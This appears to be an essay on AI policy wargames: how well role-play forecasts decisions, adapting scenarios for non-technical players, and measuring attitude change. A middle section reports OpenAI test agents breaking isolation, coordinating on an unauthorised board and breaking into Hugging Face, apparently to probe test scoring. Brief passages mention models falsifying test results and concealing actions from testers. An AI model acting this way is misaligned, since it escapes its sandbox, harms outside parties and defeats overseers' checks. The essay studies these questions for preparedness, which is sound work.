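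If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, an exercise in which superintelligence appears nine months after an AI learns to code trains people for something that won't happen, and the training could do harm. A government that expects sudden superintelligence may try to confine advanced AI to a few closely guarded companies. Narayanan and Kapoor think this would concentrate power and make society more fragile, and they would rather make society resilient to many kinds of failure.

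The designers usually reply that their scenarios are conditional, so people can prepare for one without believing it will happen. This is a good defence of RAND's exercise, because much of what its players wanted, such as better protection for water and power systems, is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. But it works badly for the AI 2027 exercise, where players consider attacking data centres or halting research worldwide. Those policies would be terrible if the premise were false, so the designers need to defend the premise itself.

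Kokotajlo's grading of his forecast should worry the sceptics somewhat, but it doesn't refute them. They distinguish between what AI can do and how quickly institutions come to depend on it, and the grading covers only what AI can do.

Designers can also argue that a good warning can prevent what it warns of. Gartenstein-Ross and Urban mention American defence games that reportedly found China would probably succeed if it invaded Taiwan. If China invaded and failed, the games might still have been good, because they could have prompted Taiwan and its friends to fix the weaknesses they revealed. This is true, but a designer can use it to explain away any result. The argument would be more persuasive if designers said beforehand what would count against their games.

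### How well games have matched real decisions

In *Professional wargaming*, Curry (2020) examined a sample of declassified wargames, from British War Office rules of 1896 to recent games about Ukraine, and found significant errors, though he still considers such games invaluable. The sample wasn't random, so we can't use it to estimate how often wargames are wrong.

The best figures come from Kesten Green, and the designers of Intelligence Rising cite research he did with colleagues. *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green, 2005) tested forecasts of eight real conflicts with the names disguised. Participants read a description and picked from a short list the decision they thought the parties had made. Experts in game theory, the mathematical study of strategy, judged alone, as did some students. Other students took the roles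 of the parties and acted the conflict out until they reached a decision. The table gives the percentage of forecasts that matched what happened.

| Conflict | Chance | Students judging alone | Game theorists | Students in roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists against their government | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| Sports players against team owners | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
| Appliance maker seeking to sell through supermarkets | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
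| Telephone company takeover | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
| Managers disputing an investment | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
| Employee disputing her pay grade | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
| Iraq and Syria over the Euphrates, 1975 | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
| Nurses' pay dispute | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
| Average | 28 | 31 | 31 | 62 |

The students in roles did best in every conflict, which was unexpected. Green had asked 77 academics, students and practitioners to guess how accurate each group would be, and their median guesses were 50% for the game theorists and 40% for the role-players. More experienced game theorists were no more accurate. *Role Thinking* (Green and Armstrong, 2011) later reported 60% accuracy for novice role-players across nine conflicts.

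Sceptics should take these results seriously, because students with no expertise, no real stakes and only a page or two of description reproduced the real decision about twice as often as experts who thought about it alone. Role-play is artificial in some ways, but it evidently captures something about how people behave when they have to deal with one another.

The results don't transfer easily to AGI, however. Green knew how each conflict had ended, so the correct answer was always on the list, and random guessing would have been right more than a quarter of the time. Nobody can write a list of outcomes for 2030 that is certain to include the correct one. His conflicts were also familiar ones, between people who wanted money, water or status. An exercise about AGI adds an actor that nobody has met and a technology whose effects the designer has to guess.

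The table also shows that single sessions are often wrong. Even with the right answer on the list, role-plays missed it 38% of the time on average, and 71% of the time in the artists' dispute. When Green combined all the runs of each conflict, he got the right answer in seven of the eight. Most of the value came from repetition, and most AI exercises have too few comparable runs to benefit from it.

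Green put only students in the roles, so his study can't show whether officials would do better. The nearest evidence comes from survey experiments, in which researchers change one detail of a question and see whether answers change. Joshua Kertzer collected 162 cases in which researchers had tried the same change on political elites and on ordinary people. After correcting for chance findings, he found that the two groups responded differently in only 19 cases (12%), which seems encouraging for anyone running an exercise with students.

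Guntermann and Lenz (2022), in *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer*, confirmed the calculation but found a problem with it. Most of the changes had no detectable effect on either group, which makes the groups look alike. The groups differed on 43% of the 28 changes that clearly affected ordinary people, and on 63% of the 30 that clearly affected elites. Selecting cases in which one group reacted exaggerates the gap, and there are few cases, so the true figure could be well below these. Even so, the 12% is not proof that students can stand in for ministers.

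Answering a survey is also different from arguing across a table for three hours. Lecture slides from ISODARCO (2024), a school on disarmament and conflict, list the difference between elite and non-elite players as an open question about wargames.

### What a handful of games can support

A single game is enough to show that a move is conceivable. When an American player quietly let Alphabet break his own government's treaty, he showed that a treaty can fail this way. Anyone drafting a real treaty can now ask what would prevent that. The idea can be judged on its merits even though the player was an amateur and the rules were odd.

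A few games can also reveal a gap in a plan. Rubel describes a homeland security game in which a state's emergency agency learned that it would get federal help in a disaster only if it formally requested it. The agency could confirm this by looking up the procedure, so nobody had to trust the game. RAND's findings are strongest when they can be checked in this way. For example, if no player knows who has the authority to shut down a compromised data centre, a lawyer can find out afterwards whether anyone does.

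Rubel is much stricter about what players merely say, and does not count an event as a wargame if its only data are participants' remarks. RAND's reports rest largely on notes of what players said. They can still be useful, but they are closer to a well-organised interview with a committee than to a test of the committee's advice.

A small set of games can't show how likely an outcome is. If only half of all possible groups would make a particular choice, all four groups in an exercise would still make it one time in 16. Even a reliable estimate of how often groups make that choice in the game wouldn't show how often governments would make it in a real crisis. More runs of the same scenario wouldn't help, because each would repeat the designer's assumptions.

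Repeating a game helps show what players are responding to, as long as the designer varies something between runs. Lamparth and colleagues could separate the effects of China's attitude and the weapon's accuracy because they had 48 teams and assigned the versions at random. Most organisers could not recruit 214 experts, so they may be tempted to use AI models as players instead and run the game thousands of times.

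Lamparth and colleagues tried this as well, with three OpenAI models that are now long out of date. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the human teams did, but the newer GPT-4 and GPT-4o did so for only ten and nine. Telling a model that its players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference, and the simulated advisers agreed with one another unrealistically often. Today's models may well do better, but somebody would have to check them against human teams again before treating their games as evidence about people.

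### A real break-in by AI agents

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, a few months after RAND's players had discussed rogue agents, agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity test went rogue and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July, OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible, and it moved to contain them, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026).

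METR investigated independently and published its findings in August. About 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers. Few people playing a rogue AI would have chosen that goal.

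The incident was far smaller than the deadly, worldwide attack in Robot Insurgency, and this time the agents' maker could identify and act against them. RAND's players also advised the President, whereas OpenAI made most of the early decisions in July. The comparison is therefore only a partial check on what the players wanted.

They were right to worry about finding the culprit. OpenAI took nine days from the start of the attack to conclude that its own agents were probably responsible. In RAND's scenario, a military mobilisation against China could have taken place during nine days of uncertainty.

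The players were much less concerned with what the companies did next. OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks, as Axios reported in August, and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic had disclosed in July that its own models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests. It halted external cybersecurity tests and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. These decisions concerned how companies train and test their models, which was not among the seven key issues that RAND drew from its four groups.

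Washington's response was slower and mostly voluntary. In September Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into the break-in, according to Axios. On 29 September, the Associated Press reported, six technology companies signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls and outside auditors, which nobody can enforce in court. Four days earlier the United States had announced a channel with China for AI incidents, much like the one RAND's players wanted. The announcement followed a summit between the two presidents, and other AI incidents had come to light by then, so the Hugging Face incident alone shouldn't get credit for the channel.

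So the players identified two real needs but largely overlooked the measures the companies took first, probably because of the roles they were given. A group playing OpenAI's managers on 20 July would have had to decide that day whether to keep training, a choice RAND's committee never faced.

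## How exercises are adapted for people with little technical background

A historian playing an OpenAI manager on 20 July would need to learn quickly what a training run is, why agents in a test might attack an outside company, and whether more training could make the agents worse. The organiser could explain this first, but then the session would begin with a long lecture, or could just announce that the AI has gone rogue and let everyone start playing immediately.

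Cutting technical explanations makes an exercise easier for newcomers to play, but it also makes the scenario harder to believe. Players who are told only that the AI is lying have to take the organiser's word for it, and many will think of films. Knowing that training rewards high scores lets them see why Halden's model might falsify its test results without any malice.

### Georgia Tech's faculty pilot

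In April 2025, the AI Safety Initiative, a student group at Georgia Tech, and the university's Model UN club designed a half-day exercise for faculty. Players represented governments, organisations and companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The organisers sent them many simulated press releases and intelligence reports about rapid advances in AI, and the players had to debate and coordinate their policies as the crises unfolded.

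One document was a preliminary report from the World Health Organization about AI-enabled pathogens spreading across Central Asia. The player representing China quickly closed the borders and brought back pandemic-era lockdowns, which caused confusion around the world and damaged the economy. Parv Mahajan, who directed the simulation, told Georgia Tech there was "no way" he could have predicted this. Later, as tensions over Taiwan rose, OpenAI's representative pushed for lucrative military contracts with the slogan "A free Taiwan is a fee Taiwan." The session ended with a discussion of how the profit motive might distort access to information and speed up an AI arms race.

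The lockdown is less surprising given that China had closed its borders and locked down cities only a few years earlier. A professor who knew little about AI but remembered the pandemic had an obvious precedent. The player representing OpenAI also relied on something familiar, a company profiting from a war. Both moves would have made sense if the virus had been natural and OpenAI had been selling ordinary weapons. The documents clearly got people to play, but these two moves don't show that the players were thinking about what was new about the AI.

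Mahajan posted the university's story about the event. It includes enthusiastic quotes from him, from the student who wrote the simulated documents and from an undergraduate researcher who took part. It doesn't quote any of the faculty.

In a later account of their year, the student organisers said they had piloted a version of the AI Futures Project's exercise, edited to be more accessible to non-technical faculty and staff with little background in the subject. This is almost certainly the event in the university's story, since the same group ran both pilots for the same audience in the same academic year. But neither account mentions the other, and the university's story doesn't mention the AI Futures Project, so the connection is an inference.

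According to the organisers, the exercise was one of the few things that attracted senior faculty, "even if they thought the game conditions were ridiculous". This criticism is probably more reliable than the praise in the university's story, because the organisers had no obvious reason to invent it. Attracting senior faculty was an achievement for a group that had struggled to find professors interested in supervising its research. But the organisers don't say which conditions the faculty found ridiculous, so another designer can't tell what to change.

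They hoped to take the exercise to public policy groups the following year. The 2025–26 retrospective from Georgia Tech's AI Safety Initiative lists speaker events, reading groups, a technical workshop and a trip to Washington, but no further exercise. The group instead engaged faculty individually. It met about eight new professors and then had verbal commitments from at least six faculty members to contribute to a research centre on AI safety.

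Perhaps the students found that conversation worked better, since a professor who finds something ridiculous can interrupt and ask about it. Turnover may also explain it, since student groups lose their organisers every year and Mahajan had apparently left for METR. Or the retrospective may have left out a small event.

### What players read beforehand

Organisers usually prepare players by sending them something to read. Those in Montréal recommend the AI 2027 scenario, but it had only just come out when Georgia Tech held its pilot, so few of the faculty there are likely to have read it.

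Advance reading is unreliable even with keen participants. Georgia Tech's AI Safety Initiative reports that people in its introductory courses often didn't do the required readings, even though they had applied to take part. The group is considering moving the reading into the sessions. A busy dean with no prior interest in AI is even less likely to read a long forecast before an afternoon exercise. The group also found that audiences struggled to follow talks explaining technical papers, and it wants future speakers to spend more time on why AI safety matters.

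A briefing at the start of the session reaches every participant. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes a crisis simulation held on 8 April 2025 alongside a symposium at Johns Hopkins SAIS, a graduate school of international affairs in Washington. The session opened with a briefing on the institute's research into malicious use of AI, failures of AI systems and cybersecurity. Participants then played American agencies, such as the State Department and the Central Intelligence Agency, and foreign governments, including China's, in a crisis that might have begun with a loss of control at an AI laboratory.

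The drawback of opening with a briefing is that players hear the organisers' worries just before being asked for their own. After the exercise, the institute concluded that existing ways of handling crises might not be equipped for the speed and ambiguity of AI threats. One attendee, Peter Huang, said that there was "no plan, no manual" for any of these contingencies. Both may well be right, but if the briefing stressed the same gaps, the discussion is weaker independent evidence for them than it seems. Designers could reduce this problem by explaining how the technology works and letting players list the dangers themselves.

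Sentient Futures, which works on the welfare of animals and other sentient beings, provided a different kind of reading for its *AGI × Animals Wargame*. It recommends emailing players an essay on strategies for animal advocates in a world with transformative AI. This preparation makes sense because players who know what their organisation wants can notice when AI gets in the way. But it doesn't seem to have been enough. One participant thought the animal groups had been "woefully underprepared" and doubted that any had worked out a strategy beforehand.

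### Roles close to what players know

Sentient Futures first ran the AI 2027 exercise unchanged to learn how it worked. Its organisers then wrote a new scenario about animal welfare for a conference, ran it, and revised it before the Warsaw game. The final version had four rounds in three hours. The organisers assigned roles by expertise. The roles included governments and AI laboratories, as well as meat companies, makers of alternative proteins, advocacy groups, funders and the media.

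The new scenario was about chicken, a subject the players understood well. It opened in January 2029 with China introducing Golden Wing, an AI system for managing caged broilers, at home and in parts of Africa. When the European Union blocked Golden Wing chicken on regulatory grounds, China offered a cage-free version. Advocates launched huge campaigns against the system in Africa but barely affected consumers, because the chicken was cheap and easy to get. People with years of experience in farm animal welfare can debate whether these events are realistic without knowing how a language model works.

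One episode also showed participants what AGI might mean. Animal rights advocates organised a strike by vegan employees at a large AI company to stop farms from using its technology. The strike worked briefly, but after the second round the exercise's organisers announced that American laboratories had built AGI. The company could now replace the strikers, and the US government ordered it to fire them. An advocate who has just lost her best source of pressure this way is more likely to remember that AGI could replace workers than one who has only read a definition.

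Familiar material didn't prevent every misunderstanding. Sentient Futures reports that several teams confused AGI with narrow AI, meaning a system built for one kind of job. They tried to use tools from one field in another, for example by choosing campaign targets with a system that modelled alternative proteins. A short explanation at the start might have prevented this confusion, which matters because the difference between the two kinds of AI made the strikers replaceable.

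Both runs of the animal version still ended with the United States and China escalating towards war and animal welfare a minor concern. The organisers say that next time they would require more of the players' actions to concern animals. They had adapted a game about an AI race, and adding chickens to the opening scene left most of its incentives in place. A designer who adapts the same exercise for a faculty of education would probably get a similar result unless schools can affect the later rounds.

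Matching roles to expertise is easiest when the players have done the real job. In two of RAND's four Robot Insurgency groups, current or former senior officials played posts they had direct experience of, according to Smith and colleagues. In other sessions, RAND gives players no fictional post and asks them to draw on their own experience. This would suit a hospital director or union official who has a lot to say about a crisis but doesn't want to play a Cabinet secretary.

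In a game with AI companies, someone has to play the head of one, and most universities have nobody who has run an AI company. The player may fall back on a caricature. At Georgia Tech, the player representing OpenAI may have portrayed the company fairly or as a cartoon villain, and the other faculty had little basis for judging which. A role sheet would help if it described what the company's leaders fear, such as losing their best researchers or their largest investor, as well as what they want.

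Roles that need no expertise can leave players with too little to do. The Endgame, a game by D. Scott Phoenix, had about 40 players at a test session in Berkeley, in teams of about three. The roles included OpenAI, Anthropic, the American and Chinese governments, "Capital" and "The Public". The three players of The Public, a role anyone can play, spent two rounds complaining and worrying, then launched some sort of coup against the US government. The game ended before anyone settled whether it had succeeded. Phoenix had already dropped the European Union because its players had little to do. Newcomers need a role they can understand and something to do from the first round, so that they don't invent something dramatic later.

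### Press releases and intelligence reports

Georgia Tech's students presented technical news as press releases and intelligence reports, which is probably the easiest of their choices to copy. Most adults know that companies write press releases to make themselves look good, and national-security staff know that a report marked "low confidence" may be wrong. A law professor who can't assess a claim about a model's abilities can still ask who is making it and why.

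The Johns Hopkins simulation gave players ambiguous intelligence about a laboratory. As the story developed, they also had to consider signs of foreign interference and the possibility that China had discovered AGI. Someone who doubts that AGI is coming could still play sincerely, because players had to decide how to respond to an alarming report that might be false. RAND's Two Moonshots similarly required players to judge whether technical claims about AI were true.

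People can read only so many documents while negotiating. If a group has 15 minutes and receives six pages, the fastest reader will end up making the decision. Releasing the news in stages helps prevent this.

Suppose a designer is adapting a briefing that states that "AI research runs ten times faster". A health official can do little with that sentence, so the designer changes it to "a year's progress about every five weeks", since five weeks is about a tenth of a year. The official can now compare the claim with her own calendar. If her department takes six months to review a new rule, AI will have made five years of progress by the time it finishes.

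The designer then writes a one-page memo to the official:

- Companies that make DNA to order use software to screen for dangerous requests. Her department approved the software last autumn, after a ten-week test.
- A university team reports that an AI model released on Monday can disguise a dangerous order so that the software passes it. Nobody has confirmed this.
- The DNA companies want to know by tonight whether to keep shipping. Vaccine makers warn that a halt would delay this winter's flu vaccine.

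She can stop all shipments while her staff repeat the test. But AI now advances about as much in ten weeks as it used to in two years, so the result may be out of date when it arrives. She can let the shipments continue and ask the AI company to withdraw its model, though she probably can't force it to. Or she can try to find out by tonight whether the university team is right. She doesn't need to know how the model disguises an order to see that her usual procedure no longer works.

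Shenk and colleagues report that in RAND's pandemic scenario, Viral Uplift, players' advice depended partly on whether they saw AI as a "force multiplier" for biological threats or a "game changer". The official with the memo faces the same question on a smaller scale. She can update the software if the new model is one more tool for criminals, but if models like it will keep appearing every few weeks, she needs something other than software that takes ten weeks to test.

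The plainer sentence, "A year's progress about every five weeks", also sounds like a fact, whereas the original sounded like a technical claim that somebody might dispute. The designer could restore the doubt by attributing the claim to someone. For example, the AI company's chief executive could announce it on the day she asks investors for money.

The designer also needs to make clear that the speedup is in AI research, which can run faster because copies of a model can write and test software day and night. Cell cultures still grow at their old speed, and patients in a trial still take months to recover. If the briefing implies that all of science is moving ten times faster, an epidemiologist will spot the mistake and reasonably distrust the rest. The briefing has to keep some technical detail because non-technical experts will check the scenario where it touches their own field.

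### Who answers technical questions

A player who reads that memo will have questions. RAND has its briefing expert answer them, which helps people who have prepared nothing.

However, the expert shouldn't answer every question. In the RAND exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, players faced a crisis in which criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model funded by the players' own government, for cyberattacks. Shamir and colleagues report that the officials taking part had no trustworthy way to assess the model's risks. They had to rely on its developer, who had an interest in making it look safe. An expert who told them how dangerous FlowGPT was would have removed one of the main problems they had to deal with in the exercise.

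In the second turn, a competitor released an equally capable "open-weight" model with few safety constraints. Outsiders can download and run such a model themselves, so the government lost any control it had through the developer. Players who didn't know what the term meant would miss why the situation had become worse. The facilitator should therefore always explain what a term means, and withhold only facts that a real government wouldn't have. A facilitator trying to preserve the mystery could easily refuse both kinds of question.

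*Test your scenario* (2026), a guide from the Australian government's National AI Centre, contains three exercises that require no knowledge of AI from participants or the facilitator. Each lasts an hour and is intended for three to five people, including the facilitator. In one, a chatbot starts giving customers misleading information. In the others, a recruitment tool raises concerns about discrimination, and a grant application written with AI turns out to contain inaccurate citations and claims.

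The centre advises facilitators to "avoid technical deep dives" and steer discussion back to who is responsible. When a participant says the company would check its policy, the facilitator asks which policy, who owns it and where it is written down. An AGI exercise could easily use the same method. A player who says the government will "work with the companies" should have to name an official, a company and a legal power.

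The rule against technical discussion is harder to apply to exercises about AGI. Most office workers have seen a chatbot get something wrong, so nobody has to explain how Sam could mislead a customer. But few have seen an AI conceal what it is doing from the people testing it. A player who asks how that could happen is asking whether the scenario is possible, and a facilitator who changes the subject will seem to have no answer. The Australian exercises avoid this problem by leaving AGI out. Their players practise finding out who is responsible for a faulty tool, but not deciding what to do about a system that nobody can reliably stop.

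An exercise is also harder to pitch at the right level when the group mixes newcomers and specialists. *Reflections from Ooty retreat 2.0*, about a week-long AI retreat in India, reports that repeating basic explanations slowed down the experienced participants, while advanced discussions excluded the newcomers, some of whom felt unprepared. It suggests requiring some prior knowledge, running separate tracks or pairing people up. In an exercise, pairing could mean giving each table a technical adviser who answers questions but has no vote. Otherwise the table may do whatever the specialist recommends, and the exercise will show only that person's views.

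### Whether a person plays the AI

In the AI 2027 exercise, someone plays the AI, as Adler did after rolling dice to decide its values. This suits people with little technical background because they can question the AI, bargain with it and gradually realise that they depend on it, all without learning how it was trained.

Having a person play the AI can mislead newcomers. They tend to read human motives into whatever that person does, and may leave thinking that a misaligned AI is one that resents us. In The Endgame, three people played "The AI", and some of the other players were unsure what the team represented. It could have been a superintelligence acting on its own, or criminals using a powerful model whose safeguards they had broken. A government would respond very differently to each. A sentence on the team's role card might have made the role clear.

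Some exercises script the AI instead of having a person play it. In RAND's exercises, players learn what the AI has done from a briefing, and the published list of roles at Georgia Tech includes only governments, companies and other organisations. A scripted AI is easier to keep consistent, and the organisers don't have to find someone who can improvise the AI's part. But players can't discover anything about the AI that the designer hasn't written, or test whether a promise would change its behaviour.

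One commenter on The Endgame suggested letting an online audience play the AI together, so that the AI could do far more thinking than any team in the room. This would address Adler's complaint that he wasn't a superintelligence, though an online crowd might struggle to agree on a plan. Participants at the Indian retreat built a computer game about election misinformation in which an AI model narrates and plays every character except the user's. The game needs no facilitator and is free to play, which would help a small college, but the retreat's organisers concluded that people playing against people would have been better.

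A scripted AI is probably the safer choice for newcomers who have only an afternoon. Having a person play the AI is worthwhile if that person understands the role well enough to explain afterwards which of the AI's choices came from its goals and which were only tactics for winning the game.

### Length and debrief

The exercises last from one to four hours. The Australian ones take an hour, The Endgame about an hour and a half, RAND's two hours, and the animal-advocacy version three. The Montréal organisers advertise three to four hours for AI 2027. Busy people are more likely to agree to a short session, but the designer has to cut more to make it fit.

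Cutting rules may help newcomers less than expected. Phoenix kept The Endgame simple partly because it had to be quick to teach. It had three rounds and no resources to manage, so players could attempt anything the game master approved. A game designer who took part, and who had only recently learned about AI risk, found this freedom confusing. He couldn't tell whether building new chip factories in Texas was a reasonable action for one turn, or whether he could do something else as well. He wanted players to have limited supplies of things like talent, money and computing power.

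People who work at an AI company already have a rough idea of what their company could do in three months, but newcomers don't. A simple limit on the number of actions they can take gives them a sense of this. Three counters, each allowing one action, would probably teach a professor more about an AI company's constraints than a page of background reading.

Short sessions also tend to leave less time for the debrief, which matters more for newcomers than for specialists. Specialists can work out for themselves which parts of a scenario were realistic, but newcomers may remember an invented detail as fact. The National AI Centre's 60-minute exercise reserves ten minutes for a wrap-up, in which the group identifies up to three problems and agrees on one to three actions it could realistically take in the next few months. This format suits a company with a faulty chatbot, but faculty who have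 just played through a possible bioattack and a crisis over Taiwan have fewer actions available to them and more questions about what to believe.

Sentient Futures asked its players what had felt realistic, what had broken and what it could improve. The useful answers included the observation that rogue individuals had a large and unpredictable influence. A designer working with newcomers could go further and hand out a page that sorts the scenario's main events into those that have already happened, those that some researchers forecast and those that the designer made up to keep the game moving. Players could then reject the made-up events without dismissing the rest.

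### When players find the scenario ridiculous

The Georgia Tech faculty may have objected because they did not understand why AI would advance so quickly. They may instead have understood this but found it absurd that so many disasters arrived in one afternoon, or they may have followed everything and thought the forecast was wrong. Each objection would need a different response, so a designer should find out which it was before changing the exercise.

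**Poor explanation** is the easiest problem to fix. When Sentient Futures' players mixed up narrow AI and AGI, or The Endgame's players couldn't tell what "The AI" was, the designers had left out something the players needed. Organisers can add the missing explanation in plain words and check that players understand it, perhaps by taking two minutes before play begins to ask someone at each table why the AI is improving so fast. If that person can't explain it, the organiser still has time to go over it again.

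**Compressed time** comes partly from the forecast and partly from the length of the session. In the AI 2027 exercise, the forecast itself has superintelligence arriving within months. Georgia Tech's players dealt with a disease outbreak, cyberattacks and a confrontation over Taiwan in half a day because that was the time available. Each event might be believable alone, but together they seem far-fetched, and a sensible person may blame the forecast for a scheduling decision.

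A designer can deal with the scheduling problem by cutting a crisis or by telling players that six quiet months have passed between rounds. RAND avoids the problem by keeping to a single crisis. If the forecast itself seems too fast, the designer could slow it down and check whether players would still face the important decisions. In many cases they would. For example, if a year's progress took five months, the health official's ten-week test would still be too slow, though less obviously, because about half a year of progress at the old pace would happen during the test.

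Better writing won't resolve real disagreement. An economist may understand exactly how AI could speed up AI research and still expect companies to take decades to reorganise around it, as Narayanan and Kapoor do. Explaining the scenario to her again would be a mistake. It would be rather insulting, and she might stop objecting out of politeness, and the organisers might then think they had persuaded her.

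It would be better to give the economist's disagreement a place in the exercise. The Ottawa workshop that Cass-Beggs and da Mota describe did this by offering several futures, and the Johns Hopkins simulation allowed players to doubt the reports they received. A designer could also ask players to write down at the start what evidence would convince them that AI was advancing this quickly, then revisit their answers in the debrief. The economist could play in good faith without pretending to accept the premise, and her answer might be one of the more useful things the organisers learned.

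Another option is to choose a less dramatic scenario. The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent*, which concerns AI and nuclear weapons, argues that discussion of military AI too often focuses on "implausible" fully autonomous systems. Subtler changes may matter more, it argues, such as how information reaches decision-makers, how much confidence they place in predictions and how little time they have. Faculty could take part in such a scenario without accepting anything very strange. But if a designer removes everything that any professor finds hard to believe, the exercise will resemble the Australian ones, which are useful but don't prepare anyone for AGI.

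Views of what is plausible also change. The faculty gave their verdict in the spring of 2025, more than a year before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. After that incident, a Democrat and a Republican in Congress proposed an "AI Kill Switch Act", which would let officials order companies to shut down dangerous models. The bill's text refers to a "loss-of-control scenario", as Ted Lieu's office reports in *White House monitors OpenAI's rogue AI incident*. A facilitator who introduces a rogue AI today can start with a news story, which takes less explaining than a forecast. But the story wouldn't make it more believable that superintelligence will follow nine months later, and a professor who called that part ridiculous in 2025 could reasonably do so again.

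## Whether playing changes attitudes to AI risk

Georgia Tech's student organisers persuaded senior faculty to spend half a day on an exercise, even though the faculty thought the game conditions were ridiculous. The exercise succeeded as a way for students to meet professors, but we can't tell whether it made the professors worry more about AI, because people can play along for half a day without changing their opinions.

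When organisers say that an exercise works, they may mean only that people came, or that they enjoyed it. They may mean that players learned something, or became more concerned about AI. The strongest claims are that players now favour a different policy, or that they later did something they wouldn't otherwise have done, such as drafting a bill. An exercise can easily achieve one of these outcomes without another. For example, a player may enjoy it without learning anything, or leave frightened of AI but still oppose all regulation of it.

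### What organisers of AI exercises have recorded

The best records are of attendance. Girven counted 52 runs and 1,400 player hours, which shows that busy people will spend two hours on a RAND exercise. He writes that each run also adds data, meaning discussions, decisions and moments of hesitation. This data can show how officials reason in a fictional crisis, but not whether they think differently about AI a week later.

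The evidence that people enjoy these exercises comes from players who chose to write about them. The post *agi development role playing game* calls a session of Intelligence Rising "very entertaining". The players in that session came from effective altruism groups in the Netherlands and elsewhere, and the post recommends that players already have a basic understanding of AI development and the risks of AGI. Their enjoyment is therefore weak evidence that a county health official would enjoy the game.

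Nobody seems to have tested what players learn. Sentient Futures noticed during its game that several teams were confusing AGI with narrower tools. Giving players the same five-question quiz before and after the exercise would take a few minutes and show whether the debrief had cleared up the confusion.

The evidence that playing raises concern about AI risk is testimony from participants. One participant in the *AGI × Animals Wargame* said that it "updated my view" of how little time animal advocates have left to shape the future. Another said the game made them sad. Both remarks come from a selection of notes that the organisers made after play, some of them paraphrased. Nobody had recorded what the participants believed beforehand. Adler, who played the AI in another session, also says playing changed how he thinks about AI risk, but he was already a safety researcher.

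RAND's reports contain many policy preferences. Smith and colleagues, for example, describe what players wanted during Robot Insurgency, but this doesn't show whether the game had changed anyone's mind. No organiser appears to have tracked what players did in the months after a game and compared them with similar people who hadn't played.

Intelligence Rising is the most likely source of better evidence. CSER says that the game's organisers survey participants before and after play, and that academic publications using these surveys and other evaluations would appear "shortly". The evaluation that Gruetzemacher and colleagues called forthcoming doesn't seem to have come out by October 2026. Nobody else appears to have published a before-and-after survey of players in an AI exercise, with or without a follow-up months later. Academic evaluations are often slow, so the delay doesn't mean that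 the results were disappointing. But no organiser can currently point to a published measurement showing that an AI exercise changed attitudes, even briefly.

### How easy it is to get an encouraging answer

If an organiser used a form after the debrief to ask players whether they were now more concerned about AI, most would probably say yes, but their answers would be weaker evidence of a change in attitude than they seem.

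Noah Wilson ran a pilot experiment in which people spent an average of three minutes on educational material about catastrophic risks from AI. Afterwards 79% said they were more concerned about those risks, and 80% said they were more supportive of federal regulation. The material may well have had some effect, but to report a change accurately, people had to remember their earlier opinions, and they could easily guess which answer the material supported. If three minutes of material can produce a figure of 79%, a similar figure after a four-hour game wouldn't show that the game was worth the extra time.

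A better way to measure a change in attitude is to ask the same questions before and after the game and calculate the difference. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), AI experts rated nine statements on a five-point scale before and after a reading. One statement was that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about. Some statements were positive about AI safety and others negative, so someone who agreed with everything wouldn't appear to have been persuaded.

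Measuring attitudes before the game matters particularly for national-security audiences. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* reports that most respondents expected AGI-like systems within a few years, and a sizeable minority feared that AI would slip out of human control. They gave these answers without having just played a game. If an organiser had run one and surveyed them only afterwards, the same answers would have looked like evidence that the game had changed their minds.

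### Climate games, with and without a comparison group

Climate educators have measured the effects of role-play much more carefully. Their best-known exercise is World Climate, in which players represent countries or groups of countries at United Nations talks and try to keep global warming well below 2°C. *Combining role-play with interactive simulation to motivate informed climate action* (Rooney-Varga, Sterman and colleagues, 2018) reports on 39 sessions with 2,042 participants in eight countries. The sessions lasted from an hour and a half to three hours.

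Players first receive a two-page briefing and negotiate. Each delegation then announces when its emissions will stop growing and how fast they will fall. The facilitator enters the pledges into a climate model, which immediately shows the expected temperature in 2100. In the researchers' experience, the first pledges always fall short, often leading to about 3.3°C of warming. Players are surprised, ask why, and learn that carbon dioxide keeps building up in the atmosphere as long as more goes in than comes out. Then they negotiate again.

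The surveys before and after play found gains on almost everything:

- The share of players who knew that humans are the main cause of climate change rose from 74% to 85%.
- The share who understood how carbon dioxide accumulates rose from 33% to 50%.
- Feelings of urgency rose by 0.38 standard deviations, intention to act by 0.28 and hope by 0.20.

A standard deviation measures how widely answers vary around the average. If the answers follow the usual bell curve, a gain of 0.38 standard deviations moves a typical player from the 50th percentile of starting answers to about the 65th. That is a modest change for one person, but a useful one for a session that costs almost nothing to run. Players who opposed government regulation of markets gained at least as much as the others, so the effect wasn't limited to people who were already inclined to agree.

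Rooney-Varga and colleagues also found that players whose sense of urgency rose tended to become more willing to act, whereas gains in knowledge made no such difference. If the same is true of AI exercises, organisers might motivate players more by creating urgency than by explaining the subject, but an inaccurate game might then motivate them just as well as an accurate one.

These results have three limitations. Only 42% of participants returned usable surveys, and people who fill in two questionnaires may be keener than those who don't. Participants took the second survey between a few minutes and several days after playing, so it can't show what they thought a year later. And the study had no comparison group, so it can't separate the game's effect from that of anything else that happened between the surveys, including the opening lecture.

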